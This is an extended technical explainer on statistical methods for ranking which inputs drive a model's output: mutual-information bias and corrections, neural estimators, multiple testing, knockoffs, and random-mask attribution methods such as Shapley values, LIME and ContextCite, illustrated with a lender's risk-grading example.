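Suppose a lender's model sorts 1,000 applications into ten risk grades. A yes-or-no field for previous defaults has a true mutual information of 0.1 nats with the grade. Two other fields, a newsletter tick box and the applicant's state (one of 50), are independent of the grade.

| Field | True value (nats) | Bias (nats) | Expected score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
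| Previous default | 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.1045 |
| Newsletter tick box | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| State | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

State ranks first, with more than twice the score of the only relevant field. The figure of 0.22 is approximate because 50 states and ten grades make 500 combinations, which average only two records each. If all combinations are equally likely, a more exact calculation gives about 0.26.

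A second log of the same length would almost certainly lead to the same mistake. *Ranking by Dependence* (Steck, 2012) gives the standard deviation of the plug-in estimate under independence as about √((r − 1)(s − 1)/2)/N. For state this is 0.015 nats, far too small for its score to fall to 0.1 by chance. The lender would need more than 2,200 records to expect previous default to rank first.

Bâ gives an example with fewer categories, a made-up but realistic table of three driver age groups and four levels of insurance claim. The true mutual information is 0.0097 nats, and with 100 records the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times as large. Bâ recommends correcting the estimate for up to 200 records and considers the correction optional from 500, which suits a table with twelve cells. The lender's log has 1,000 records but still needs the correction, because the need depends on the number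 of records per cell.

Conditional mutual information has the same problem, as *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) notes. Each value of the third variable Z needs its own table of X against Y, so the bias is about |Z| times as large, where |Z| is the number of values Z can take. Once the lender conditions on state, the bias adds about 0.225 nats to the newsletter tick box's score instead of 0.0045. *MCIR* (2026), whose attribution method uses plug-in conditional mutual information, warns that the bias can become substantial as the number of bins or conditioning variables grows. The bias can also affect the selection criteria JMI and CMIM, because both depend on estimates for three variables at once.

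### Correcting for chance

The Miller–Madow correction subtracts (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2N) from the plug-in estimate. In the lender's example, it reduces the score for state from about 0.26 to 0.035 nats, which puts previous default first. It works less well as the records are spread over more combinations. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares it with three other corrections on data from neural networks. When states repeated often in the sample, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between random seeds. When repeats were rare, it averaged 3.739 bits and produced estimates as low as −3.169 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. The other corrections also failed there, but their estimates looked plausible and would not have alerted a user to the problem.

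For a field with many values and an output with few, *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) proposes a dedicated estimator. A more general solution is to measure the effect of chance directly with a permutation null:

1. Shuffle the output column, which breaks any link with the field but leaves the frequency of every value unchanged.
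2. Compute the score on the shuffled log.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times to obtain the null distribution, the scores that the field would get by chance.
4. Subtract the average of these scores from the real one.

This also works for correlation, HSIC or any other score, and it doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation. It assumes the records are interchangeable. If some applicants appear several times, shuffling individual records makes the null distribution too narrow, so the investigator should keep each applicant's records together.

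Subtracting the average removes the bias but leaves the spread. Scores for fields with many values still vary more, so in a long list of irrelevant fields, those fields are more likely to rank near the top. Dividing the corrected score by the standard deviation of the null distribution would fix this for irrelevant fields. However, *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) shows that when a real relationship exists, standardised scores are biased towards fields with more records or fewer categories. A correlation of 0.05 in 10,000 records is about five standard deviations from zero, while a correlation of 0.4 in 100 records is about four, so the standardised score ranks the much weaker relationship first. Ranking by p-values has the same effect, because a p-value measures the evidence that a relationship exists, not how strong the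 relationship is.

Steck proposes a compromise:

SI = √(2N · I) − √((r − 1)(s − 1))

Here I is the plug-in estimate. SI behaves like a standardised score for weak relationships and follows the mutual information itself for strong ones. Steck tested it on simulated data with ten binary and ten four-valued features. When the binary features were slightly more informative, bias-corrected mutual information still tended to select a four-valued one in small samples, while SI selected a binary one. But SI also selected a binary feature in small samples when the four-valued ones were better, an error Steck defends as a preference for the simpler hypothesis.

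### Adjusted mutual information

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for chance and has a fixed scale. It comes from research on clustering, where analysts compare two ways of sorting the same items into groups. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2009) compared thousands of random groupings with one treated as the true grouping. Normalised mutual information, which divides by the entropies but doesn't correct for chance, rose steadily with the number of groups, so a random grouping into seven clusters was more likely to score highest than one into three.

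The adjusted version, which they studied in more detail in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (2010), is

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (½(H(X) + H(Y)) − E[I])

E[I] is the average mutual information over all possible shuffles. Let aᵢ be the number of records with the i-th value of X, bⱼ the number with the j-th value of Y, and n the number with both. The average is then

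E[I] = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₙ (n/N) log(N n / (aᵢ bⱼ)) P(n)

P(n) is the hypergeometric probability that a random shuffle produces exactly n such records. The formula gives the exact average over shuffles, so no shuffling is needed. AMI is 1 when each variable determines the other and averages 0 when the two are unrelated. Some versions use the larger of the two entropies in the denominator instead of their average.

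In the lender's example, state has an AMI of about 0, and previous default has an AMI of about 0.07 if both answers are equally common. But the denominator also affects the order of relevant fields. If state exceeded its chance level by 0.1 nats, as previous default does, its AMI would be only about 0.035, because a field with 50 values has a much higher entropy. AMI measures how similar two groupings are, and a field with many values can't closely match ten grades. An investigator who wants to know how much each field reveals about the output can rank by I − E[I], without the denominator. This choice matters for the ranking of a language model's inputs by AMI described in a later section.

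*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2016) recommends AMI over the adjusted Rand index, another chance-corrected measure, when the reference grouping is unbalanced and has small groups. This favours AMI for rare outputs, such as a few refusals among thousands of replies.

### Continuous variables

For continuous fields and outputs, such as income or a log-probability, the plug-in estimate depends on the number of bins. With 1,000 records, ten bins for each variable add about 0.04 nats of bias, and thirty bins add about 0.42. Three bins would keep the bias low but could hide a relationship that rises and falls within a bin. All fields should at least have the same number of bins, so that their biases are similar.

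Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger published an alternative in 2004 that needs no bins. Their estimator, known as KSG, works with distances between records:

1. For each record, find its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two records is the larger of their differences in x and in y.
2. Count the records that are closer than this distance in x alone, and call the number nₓ.
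3. Do the same for y to obtain n_y.
4. Average over all records and compute

I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

The digamma function ψ is close to a logarithm. If X and Y are strongly related, records close in x are also close in y, so the k-th neighbour is nearby, both counts are small and the estimate is high. If the variables are unrelated, the k-th neighbour is further away, and the counts include many records that are close in only one variable. The method uses short distances where records are dense. Categorical data need a modified version, because many records are then at a distance of exactly zero.

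Distances become less useful when X is an image or a long vector of activations. Neural estimators instead train a network T to tell real pairs (x, y) from pairs in which someone has shuffled the y values. MINE, which Mohamed Ishmael Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the bound

I(X; Y) ≥ E_real[T(x, y)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(x, y)]

InfoNCE, which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues published in the same year, gives the network one x and K candidates for its partner, only one of which is real:

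I(X; Y) ≥ E[ log ( exp T(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp T(xᵢ, yⱼ)) ) ]

The sum in the denominator includes the real pair, so the fraction cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed log K. With batches of K = 128, the limit is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits, however long the network trains.

A different formula couldn't remove this kind of limit altogether. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any method whose lower bound on mutual information is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They prove that with N ≥ 50 samples, the bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats in at least 96% of cases. That is 18.8 nats for 1,000 samples and 32.6 nats for a million.

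Their proof uses the fact that mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. For any distribution with very high entropy, they construct another that keeps the common values but merges the long tail of rare ones into a limited number. A sample of size N will rarely contain the same tail value twice under either distribution, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. Because the bound has to be correct for the distribution with less entropy, it must also be low for the original. McAllester and Stratos add that the MINE paper misapplied an inequality in deriving its result that a moderate number of samples is enough for accurate estimates.

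These ceilings rarely matter when the output is a label. With ten risk grades, no field can have more than ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of mutual information with the output. They become important when both variables can take many values, as when a researcher compares whole prompts with internal activations. All the top candidates could then reach the same ceiling, and the ranking among them would be arbitrary.

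### What estimator benchmarks found

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, tested neural estimators on data whose true mutual information was known. They generated ten pairs of related hidden variables and used random networks to expand each side to 500 numbers. When the true value was 4 bits, a few hundred samples were enough for an accurate estimate. At 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, the limit set by its batch size of 128. SMILE, a version of MINE that limits the network's output, greatly overestimated the value in large samples. With 4 bits spread over 500 hidden variables, even about 100,000 samples were too few.

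They also provide a check for bias, in which the investigator estimates mutual information on the whole log, on halves, on thirds and so on, then plots the estimates against the number of parts. If the points form a straight line, extending it to zero parts gives an estimate for unlimited data. If they curve, the investigator should report that the estimate failed. The check also suits plug-in estimates, whose bias is inversely proportional to the sample size and therefore grows linearly with the number of parts.

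With this check and a new rule for when to stop training, Abdelaleem and colleagues matched or improved on plain InfoNCE across 40 standard datasets. On one with 50 dimensions per variable and a true value of 1.62 nats, their estimate was 1.60 ± 0.03, and plain InfoNCE gave 1.40. On 16,384 pairs of noisy handwritten digits that shared only the digit, the true value was about 3.3 bits and their estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12. They designed the method and most of these tests, but the 40 datasets came from another group.

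In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared nearest-neighbour, neural-bound and generative estimators. On synthetic data, they varied the true mutual information from 0 to 10 nats and averaged ten runs per setting. They also paired real images so that each pair shared a known amount of information, for example through their class or brightness. The table gives the error in nats for three of the image tests.

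| Estimator | CIFAR-10 images as 16 numbers, true value 2.0 | CIFAR-10 images as 512 numbers, true value 2.0 | Raw MNIST pixels, true value 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.01 | Timed out | Timed out |
| MINE | 0.01 | 0.04 | 2.30 |
| InfoNCE | 0.02 | 0.02 | Timed out |
| MINDE-C (generative) | 0.19 | Numerical failure | 0.93 |

No method was best in every setting. KSG worked very well once another network had compressed the images to 16 numbers, but it failed with 512. In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than neural bounds and took far less computation. Generative estimators worked best when mutual information was very high, but they needed the most data. Foresti and colleagues also found that every method's estimates levelled off at high values, even for two variables with a simple linear relationship. In that case, mutual information depends only on the correlation,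 but near a correlation of 1 it changes so quickly that a tiny error in the correlation causes a large error in the estimate.

These results favour KSG for ranking numeric fields against a score, since each comparison involves only two numeric variables. Ranking is harder when a log mixes numbers and categories. If an investigator uses KSG for income and the plug-in formula for state, the two estimates have different biases, and their order may reflect the choice of estimator. Subtracting a permutation null from each estimate makes the comparison fairer.

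### Information that a predictor can use

Mutual information counts every dependence, including those that no practical predictor could find. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original for someone with unlimited computing power, and almost none for anyone else without the key. Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed V-information in 2020 to measure what a chosen class of predictors, V, can extract:

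I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log q(Y | X) that any predictor q in V can achieve. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that don't see X. V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V contains only straight-line predictors, the earlier example Y = X² has zero V-information, although its mutual information is 0.92 bits.

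Unlike mutual information, V-information is asymmetric, because predicting Y from X may be easier than predicting X from Y. Processing X can also increase its V-information about Y, as decrypting a message does, but cannot increase its mutual information with Y.

An investigator can estimate the score by training one predictor with the field and one without, then comparing their average log loss on records that neither has seen. If the field lowers the loss from 2.30 to 2.19 nats, its score is 0.11 nats for that class of predictors. Testing on new records removes most of the upward bias. A predictor that memorised chance patterns between state and risk grade would do worse on new applications than one that ignored state, so the score for state would be negative instead of 0.26.

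The drawbacks are that each field needs its own small predictor and that the ranking depends on the predictor class V. For example, a field can rank low for linear predictors and high for decision trees. An investigator should state which class was used. A low score shows only that predictors in that class got nothing useful from the field.

### Uncertainty in the ranks

Even an unbiased score varies from one log to another. The standard error of a correlation r is about (1 − r²)/√N, which is just under 0.05 for moderate correlations and 400 records. Suppose one field has a measured correlation of 0.30 with the output and another has 0.25. If their errors are independent, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.065. Even if the true correlations are exactly 0.30 and 0.25, a new log of the same length would reverse the order about 22% of the time. The lender would need around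 2,700 records for the difference to reach two standard errors.

For mutual information between discrete variables, Stefani, Huber and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, derive intervals that hold for any distribution and sample size. But an interval for each score doesn't directly show how uncertain its rank is. The bootstrap can estimate this:

1. Draw N records from the log at random, allowing repeats.
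2. Recompute every score and rank the features.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. For each feature, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks.

A field whose rank ranges from 1 to 2 has a fairly secure position, but one whose rank ranges from 3 to 19 is better described as somewhere in the top half of forty. Peter Hall and Hugh Miller showed in 2009 that these ranges can be too narrow or too wide, particularly when many features are nearly tied. They proposed drawing fewer than N records each time, but the investigator then has to choose how many.

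The bootstrap can also make a biased ranking look reliable. Each resample adds its own chance patterns to those already in the log, so the plug-in bias occurs twice. State would come first in almost every resample, giving it a rank range of 1 to 1. The investigator therefore needs to correct each score for chance within every resample before ranking the features.

### Searching through thousands of features

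The highest score in a long list of candidates is also partly due to luck. With 400 records, the correlation of an unrelated feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 10,000 such correlations will be about four standard deviations from zero, or 0.2. A researcher who tested only that feature would calculate a p-value of about 0.00006 and might consider the result certain.

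The same chance error inflates the scores of real features that reach the top. A simple remedy is to use one half of the log to choose the features and the other half to compute their reported scores.

The right cut-off depends on which mistakes matter. Accepting every p-value below 0.05 would let through about 500 of the 10,000 unrelated features. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which makes even one false positive unlikely. With 400 records, a feature would then need a correlation of about 0.23 to pass, so many real but weaker relationships would be missed.

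Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features. The investigator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i at which

pᵢ ≤ i q / m

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts m features by p-value, smallest first, and sets a limit of k × q/m at position k, where q is the acceptable share of false positives among the selected features, such as 10%. It selects all features up to the last position where the p-value is within the limit. Suppose exactly 50 of 10,000 features have p-values of 0.0005 or less. The limit at position 50 is 50 × 0.1/10,000 = 0.0005, so all 50 are selected. Chance alone would produce about five p-values that low, which is 10% of the selection. A permutation test needs at least 1,999 shuffles to produce a p-value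 as small as 0.0005. The procedure keeps the expected share of false positives at or below q when the tests are independent or positively related in a specific way, and a stricter version covers every other case.

### Knockoffs

Under the tests above, a feature is a false discovery only if it has no relation to the output, so a feature that just copies a relevant one will pass. The knockoff filter tests whether a feature is still related to the output once all the other features are known. Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced it in 2015, and Naylor and colleagues use it in their selection method.

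The investigator creates each feature's artificial copy, its knockoff, without looking at the output. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. The investigator then scores both and subtracts:

W = score of the real feature − score of its knockoff

If the feature adds nothing to the others, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore provides an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. For an acceptable share q, the filter selects every feature with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive threshold that satisfies

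(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

If 40 features score above t and 3 score below −t, the estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%. Because the numerator is at least 1, any selection that meets a 10% target must contain at least ten features.

The coin flips from the first section show why this works. Field B matches field A 90% of the time, and the model uses only A. B's knockoff must also match A 90% of the time, so on average it has the same mutual information with the output as B. B's score of 0.53 bits therefore gives it no advantage over its knockoff. But if B were a perfect copy of A, the knockoffs would also be perfect copies, and the filter could select neither field.

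Valid knockoffs require a good model of the input distribution. Such a model is hard to build for real loan applications but easy for an investigator who generates test inputs at random. The knockoffs themselves are drawn at random, so a second run on the same log may select different features.

### Stability of the selected set

Investigators often need only a shortlist and don't care about the order within it. They can measure how much the list changes by repeating the selection on M resamples of the log. Sarah Nogueira, Konstantinos Sechidis and Gavin Brown proposed a stability measure for this purpose in 2018:

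Stability = 1 − [ (1/d) Σ s_f² ] / [ (k/d)(1 − k/d) ]

Here d is the number of features, k is the average number selected per resample, and s_f² is the variance of feature f's selection across the resamples, counting 1 if it is selected and 0 if not. Stability is 1 if every resample gives the same set and averages 0 if the sets are random. The measure allows sets of different sizes and comes with a confidence interval.

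Suppose a method selects ten of forty fields. It picks the same eight every time and the other two at random from the remaining 32. Any two of its selections share about 81% of their fields on average. But two sets of ten chosen entirely at random would share 25%, and correcting for this gives a stability of about 0.75.

The value can be low even when the selections contain nearly the same information. For example, a method that penalises redundancy may select annual income in one resample and monthly pay in the next, although the two are almost interchangeable. An uncorrected plug-in score would select state every time, so a high value doesn't show that the selected fields are relevant. Resampling the log holds the model fixed, so it can't capture the randomness between training runs that affects scores for training examples.

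## What changes when inputs are masked at random?

Fields in a log can be correlated for reasons unrelated to the model. An investigator who can query the model can remove this problem by randomly choosing which parts of an input the model receives. Even a simple score such as correlation then estimates the effect of an intervention.

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Divide one input into n parts, such as the fields of a form, the sentences of a document or the patches of an image.
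2. For each part, toss a coin to set its mask bit mᵢ, which is 1 if the part stays visible and 0 if it is hidden.
3. Send the masked input to the model and record the output f, such as the log-probability of "declined".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new coin tosses until there are N outputs.
5. For each part, divide the covariance between its mask bit and the output by the variance of the mask bit.

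The result explains a single case, since the masks create the variation that correlation needs.

### From covariance to an average effect

Let p be the probability that a part stays visible. Because mᵢ is either 0 or 1, its covariance with the output is

Cov(mᵢ, f) = E[mᵢ f] − E[mᵢ] E[f]

= p E[f | mᵢ = 1] − p ( p E[f | mᵢ = 1] + (1 − p) E[f | mᵢ = 0] )

= p(1 − p) ( E[f | mᵢ = 1] − E[f | mᵢ = 0] )

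The variance of mᵢ is p(1 − p), so dividing by it leaves a difference between two averages:

Cov(mᵢ, f) / Var(mᵢ) = E[f | mᵢ = 1] − E[f | mᵢ = 0]

This algebra holds for any yes-or-no variable, including one from a log. In the coin-flip example, field B usually matches A but has no effect, yet its ratio in the log is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The ratio becomes a causal effect because the mask bits are independent. Queries that show part i and queries that hide it have, on average, the same other parts visible. In Pearl's notation, E[f | mᵢ = 1] equals E[f | do(mᵢ = 1)]. If the investigator hides A and B by separate coin tosses and replaces whatever is hidden with a fixed value, B's expected score is zero.

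When all parts of the input have the same chance of staying visible, Pearson's correlation gives the same ranking because it multiplies every effect by the same constant. Each effect is the effect of hiding a part, averaged over many incomplete versions of the input, and it can differ from the effect of changing that part's value in the complete input.

### Banzhaf and Shapley values

With p = ½, every subset of parts is equally likely, and the average effect is the Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of voting power. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, define it as

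Banzhaf(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every subset S without i

Here v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are visible. The Shapley value averages the same differences but gives equal weight to each subset size instead of each subset:

Shapley(i) = (1/n) Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ] / C(n − 1, |S|)

C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S| that can be drawn from the other n − 1 inputs. On a form with forty fields, about 96% of random masks leave between 14 and 26 fields visible, so the Banzhaf value mostly measures a field's effect on forms that are about half empty. The Shapley value gives as much weight to adding a field to a blank form as to adding it to a half-empty one.

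Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ even for a simple model. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three fields are all visible and 0 otherwise. Each field changes the output only when the other two are visible, which is one of the four possible subsets of those two, so its Banzhaf value is ¼. Its Shapley value is ⅓. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for the blank one, while Banzhaf values may not.

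### How many queries does a ranking need?

If half the N queries show a part and half hide it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about

√( σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) ) = 2σ/√N

where σ is the standard deviation of the output. With σ = 1, 400 queries give a standard error of 0.1. Comparing two parts is harder, because the gap between their scores contains both errors and has a standard error of 2√2/√N. For a gap of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, the investigator needs about 12,800 queries. The number of parts doesn't appear in the formula.

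The investigator can reduce the noise without sending more queries by fitting a linear regression on all the mask bits together. Much of the output's variation comes from the other bits, which are known, and the regression removes it. If the bits explain 91% of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is 0.3, and about 1,150 queries are enough to resolve the same gap.

Liu and colleagues proved that such a regression, fitted to all 2ⁿ masks, gives the Banzhaf values exactly. They then tested it on random samples of masks. With 400 queries on a German credit dataset with 20 fields, the regression's median squared error was 0.09% of the squared size of the true values, compared with 5.1% for the difference in averages. Their version also pairs every mask with its opposite, which hides the parts that the first mask showed. Subtracting the two outputs cancels the baseline and every interaction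 between two parts.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) made this approach popular. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. In the usual version, the simple model g is a weighted sum of the mask bits, and LIME chooses the weights that minimise

Σ π(m) [ f(m) − g(m) ]² + a penalty on complexity

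The function π gives more weight to masks that leave the input close to the original. The parts are usually words for text, and for images they are superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels).

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME's weighting was a matter of judgement. They proved that one particular choice, with no penalty, gives the Shapley values:

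π(m) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) k (n − k) ]

where k is the number of visible parts. This method is KernelSHAP. With forty fields, all the masks that show a single field have about ten times the total weight of all those that show twenty. The weight is infinite for the blank and full inputs, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between the two outputs.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP as drawing masks by fair coin tosses and then applying these weights. That would work badly for a form with forty fields, because fewer than one mask in ten billion would show or hide exactly one field. It is better to draw the number of visible fields first, with probability proportional to the total weight of all masks with that number.

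### RISE and HSIC attribution

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) applies random masks to images. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score each pixel by the average output when it is visible:

RISE(i) = E[f | mᵢ = 1]

This average equals E[f] plus (1 − p) times the average effect, so the ranking is the same as before even though nothing is subtracted. Petsiuk and colleagues divide by the expected number of times a pixel is visible, not the actual number. A pixel that happens to be visible more often than expected therefore gets a higher score even if it is irrelevant, which is one reason the method needs many masks. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

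They also draw each mask as a coarse 7 × 7 grid, enlarge it with smooth edges and shift it at random, rather than masking each pixel independently. This leaves far fewer combinations to sample, but neighbouring pixels are often visible together, so a pixel's score can rise because a neighbour is important.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) replaces the average with HSIC, the kernel score described earlier as a filter. For each of 49 patches, it measures the dependence between the patch's mask bit and the output. HSIC compares the whole distribution of outputs with and without the patch. If hiding a patch makes the output swing between 0.1 and 0.9 instead of staying at 0.5, the patch's average effect may be zero, but its HSIC is positive. But HSIC has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a patch supports the predicted label or counts against it.

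Novello and colleagues compared several methods on 1,000 images. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and averages the model's confidence along the way, so a lower score is better. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, and a higher score is better. The table shows their results for the network ResNet50.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.186 | 0.472 | 6.5 |
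| KernelSHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 | 4.1 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.4 |
| HSIC, 764 queries | 0.106 | 0.470 | 1.0 |
| HSIC, 1,536 queries | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.7 |

HSIC was fastest and did best on deletion, while RISE did best on insertion. Novello and colleagues suggest that deletion favours sharply focused maps and insertion favours the more diffuse maps that RISE produces, in which case the ranking depends partly on the choice of test.

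### ContextCite

A chatbot often answers from documents placed in its prompt, and a user may want to know which sentences led to a particular statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, answer this with random masks. They delete each sentence with probability ½ and compute the probability P that the model would still generate the original statement. They convert it to log(P/(1 − P)), which has no upper or lower limit and therefore suits a linear model better. They then fit one weight per sentence by LASSO, a regression that minimises

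Σ [ f(m) − b − Σ wᵢmᵢ ]² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 outputs, but LASSO can work if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common. A small number of queries is therefore suitable for finding large effects but not for ranking small ones.

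ContextCite was tested on summaries and answers from the language models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 queries, it matched or outperformed scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. In another test, malicious instructions were hidden in the context, and ContextCite ranked them first more than 95% of the time.

Random deletion also handles repeated information better than removing one sentence at a time. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. With random masks, the fact is always available when the first sentence is visible, and available half the time when that sentence is deleted. Each sentence therefore gets credit for half the effect.

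ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed piece of text, which some commercial services don't provide. A smaller model could replace the original, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that this makes the attributions less faithful.

### Interactions between parts

LIME, KernelSHAP and ContextCite usually give each part of the input one number and predict the output by adding up the numbers. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a problem with this approach using the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, although the positive meaning comes from the pair.

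In an idealised version, the output is 1 if both words are visible or both are hidden, and −1 if only one is visible. Showing "never" raises the output by 2 when "fails" is visible and lowers it by 2 when "fails" is hidden. Each word's average effect is zero, as it was for the two tick boxes in the XOR example.

A Fourier expansion gives every combination of parts its own number:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T), summed over every set of parts T

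The sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the parts in T are visible. In the idealised sentence, the coefficient F for the pair is 1 and all the others are zero. A part's Banzhaf value is −2 times its own coefficient, so it does not reflect interactions. The Shapley value also includes shares of the interactions among three, five or any other odd number of parts, but it is still only one number per part.

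The expansion also gives an upper limit on how much of the output's variance an additive explanation can capture. When fair coin tosses decide which parts are masked, that variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. An additive model can explain only the share that comes from the coefficients of single parts. More queries make the estimates of that share more precise but don't raise the limit.

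Searching for interactions one by one is impractical, since 100 parts form about 79 million combinations of up to five. SPEX assumes that only a few have large coefficients and designs its masks to find them:

1. It queries structured sets of masks, chosen so that a Fourier transform adds the unknown coefficients together in a few hundred groups.
2. It repeats the queries with certain mask bits flipped. If a group contains one large coefficient, flipping bits changes its sign in a pattern that depends on which parts belong to the interaction.
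3. It reads the pattern with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals.
4. It uses the coefficients it has found to separate others that share a group, and repeats until no more appear.

With the settings Kang and colleagues used, SPEX needs roughly 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log n queries. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the outputs for new masks up to 20% better than additive methods. For one question with a 128-sentence context, its strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

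About 20,000 queries for 100 parts is still too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using another regularity, which is that when several parts have a large interaction, smaller combinations of those parts usually have large coefficients too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, more than 80% of the combinations formed by dropping one part from a leading interaction were also among the leading ones.

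ProxySPEX draws ordinary random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the language model's outputs. These are small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree that splits on one word and then on another can represent their interaction. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without querying the language model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the two tasks Butler and colleagues examined. A final regression adjusts the coefficients if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

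ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the queries on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Running time fell less, by factors of about three and five, because fitting the trees also takes time. Butler and colleagues also compared both methods with LASSO on four datasets, using between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n queries for an input with n parts, or about 1,300 to 5,300 queries for 100 parts. LASSO's accuracy levelled off within this range, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the higher query counts.

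The saving depends on interactions among many inputs being accompanied by effects among fewer of them. In a simulation with five-way interactions and no smaller effects, the trees did poorly. The idealised "never fails" sentence poses the same problem. Splitting on either word alone doesn't improve the prediction, so there is no basis for making the first split, though real sentences are rarely this symmetrical.

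### Are masked inputs too unnatural?

The main objection to random masking is that the masked inputs may be unlike anything the model saw in training. A lender's model trained on complete forms may treat a blank income field as a warning sign, and the field's score would then partly measure the model's reaction to blanks. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an image classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. Blurring the hidden area instead of blanking it avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often recognise what is under the blur.

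The usual tests of these methods (deletion, insertion, and the accuracy tests for SPEX and ProxySPEX) also use masked inputs. They measure how well an explanation predicts the model's response to those inputs. The model may process complete inputs differently, so these tests can't show whether the explanation holds for them.

One reply is to fill the hidden parts with realistic values. Lundberg and Lee set out three ways to do this, which the lender could apply to a hidden income field:

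| Replacement | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | The average income | One query per mask, but the completed form may be unrealistic |
| Resampling | The income of a randomly chosen applicant | Several queries per mask, or more noise |
| Conditional replacement | An income typical of applicants with the same visible fields | The same, plus a model of how the fields go together |

Averaging over ten resampled values for each of 400 masks takes 4,000 queries. Each value is realistic by itself, but together they can form unrealistic combinations, such as a student's income with a surgeon's mortgage. Conditional replacement avoids such combinations but requires a good model of the inputs. For a document, the investigator could ask another language model to write the missing sentences.

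Conditional replacement can also give credit to a field that the model ignores, as the earlier example with two identical inputs showed. In the coin-flip example, suppose A and B are both heads, which counts as 1. If the investigator replaces hidden fields with fresh coin flips, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0. With conditional replacement, when A is hidden and B is visible, A is filled in as heads 90% of the time, so showing B raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.9. When A is visible, showing B changes nothing. B's score is the average of 0.4 and 0, or 0.2, and A's falls to 0.3. The mask bits are still random, but hiding B now also changes the value the model receives for A when A is hidden.

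## Does a high score mean that the feature causes the output?

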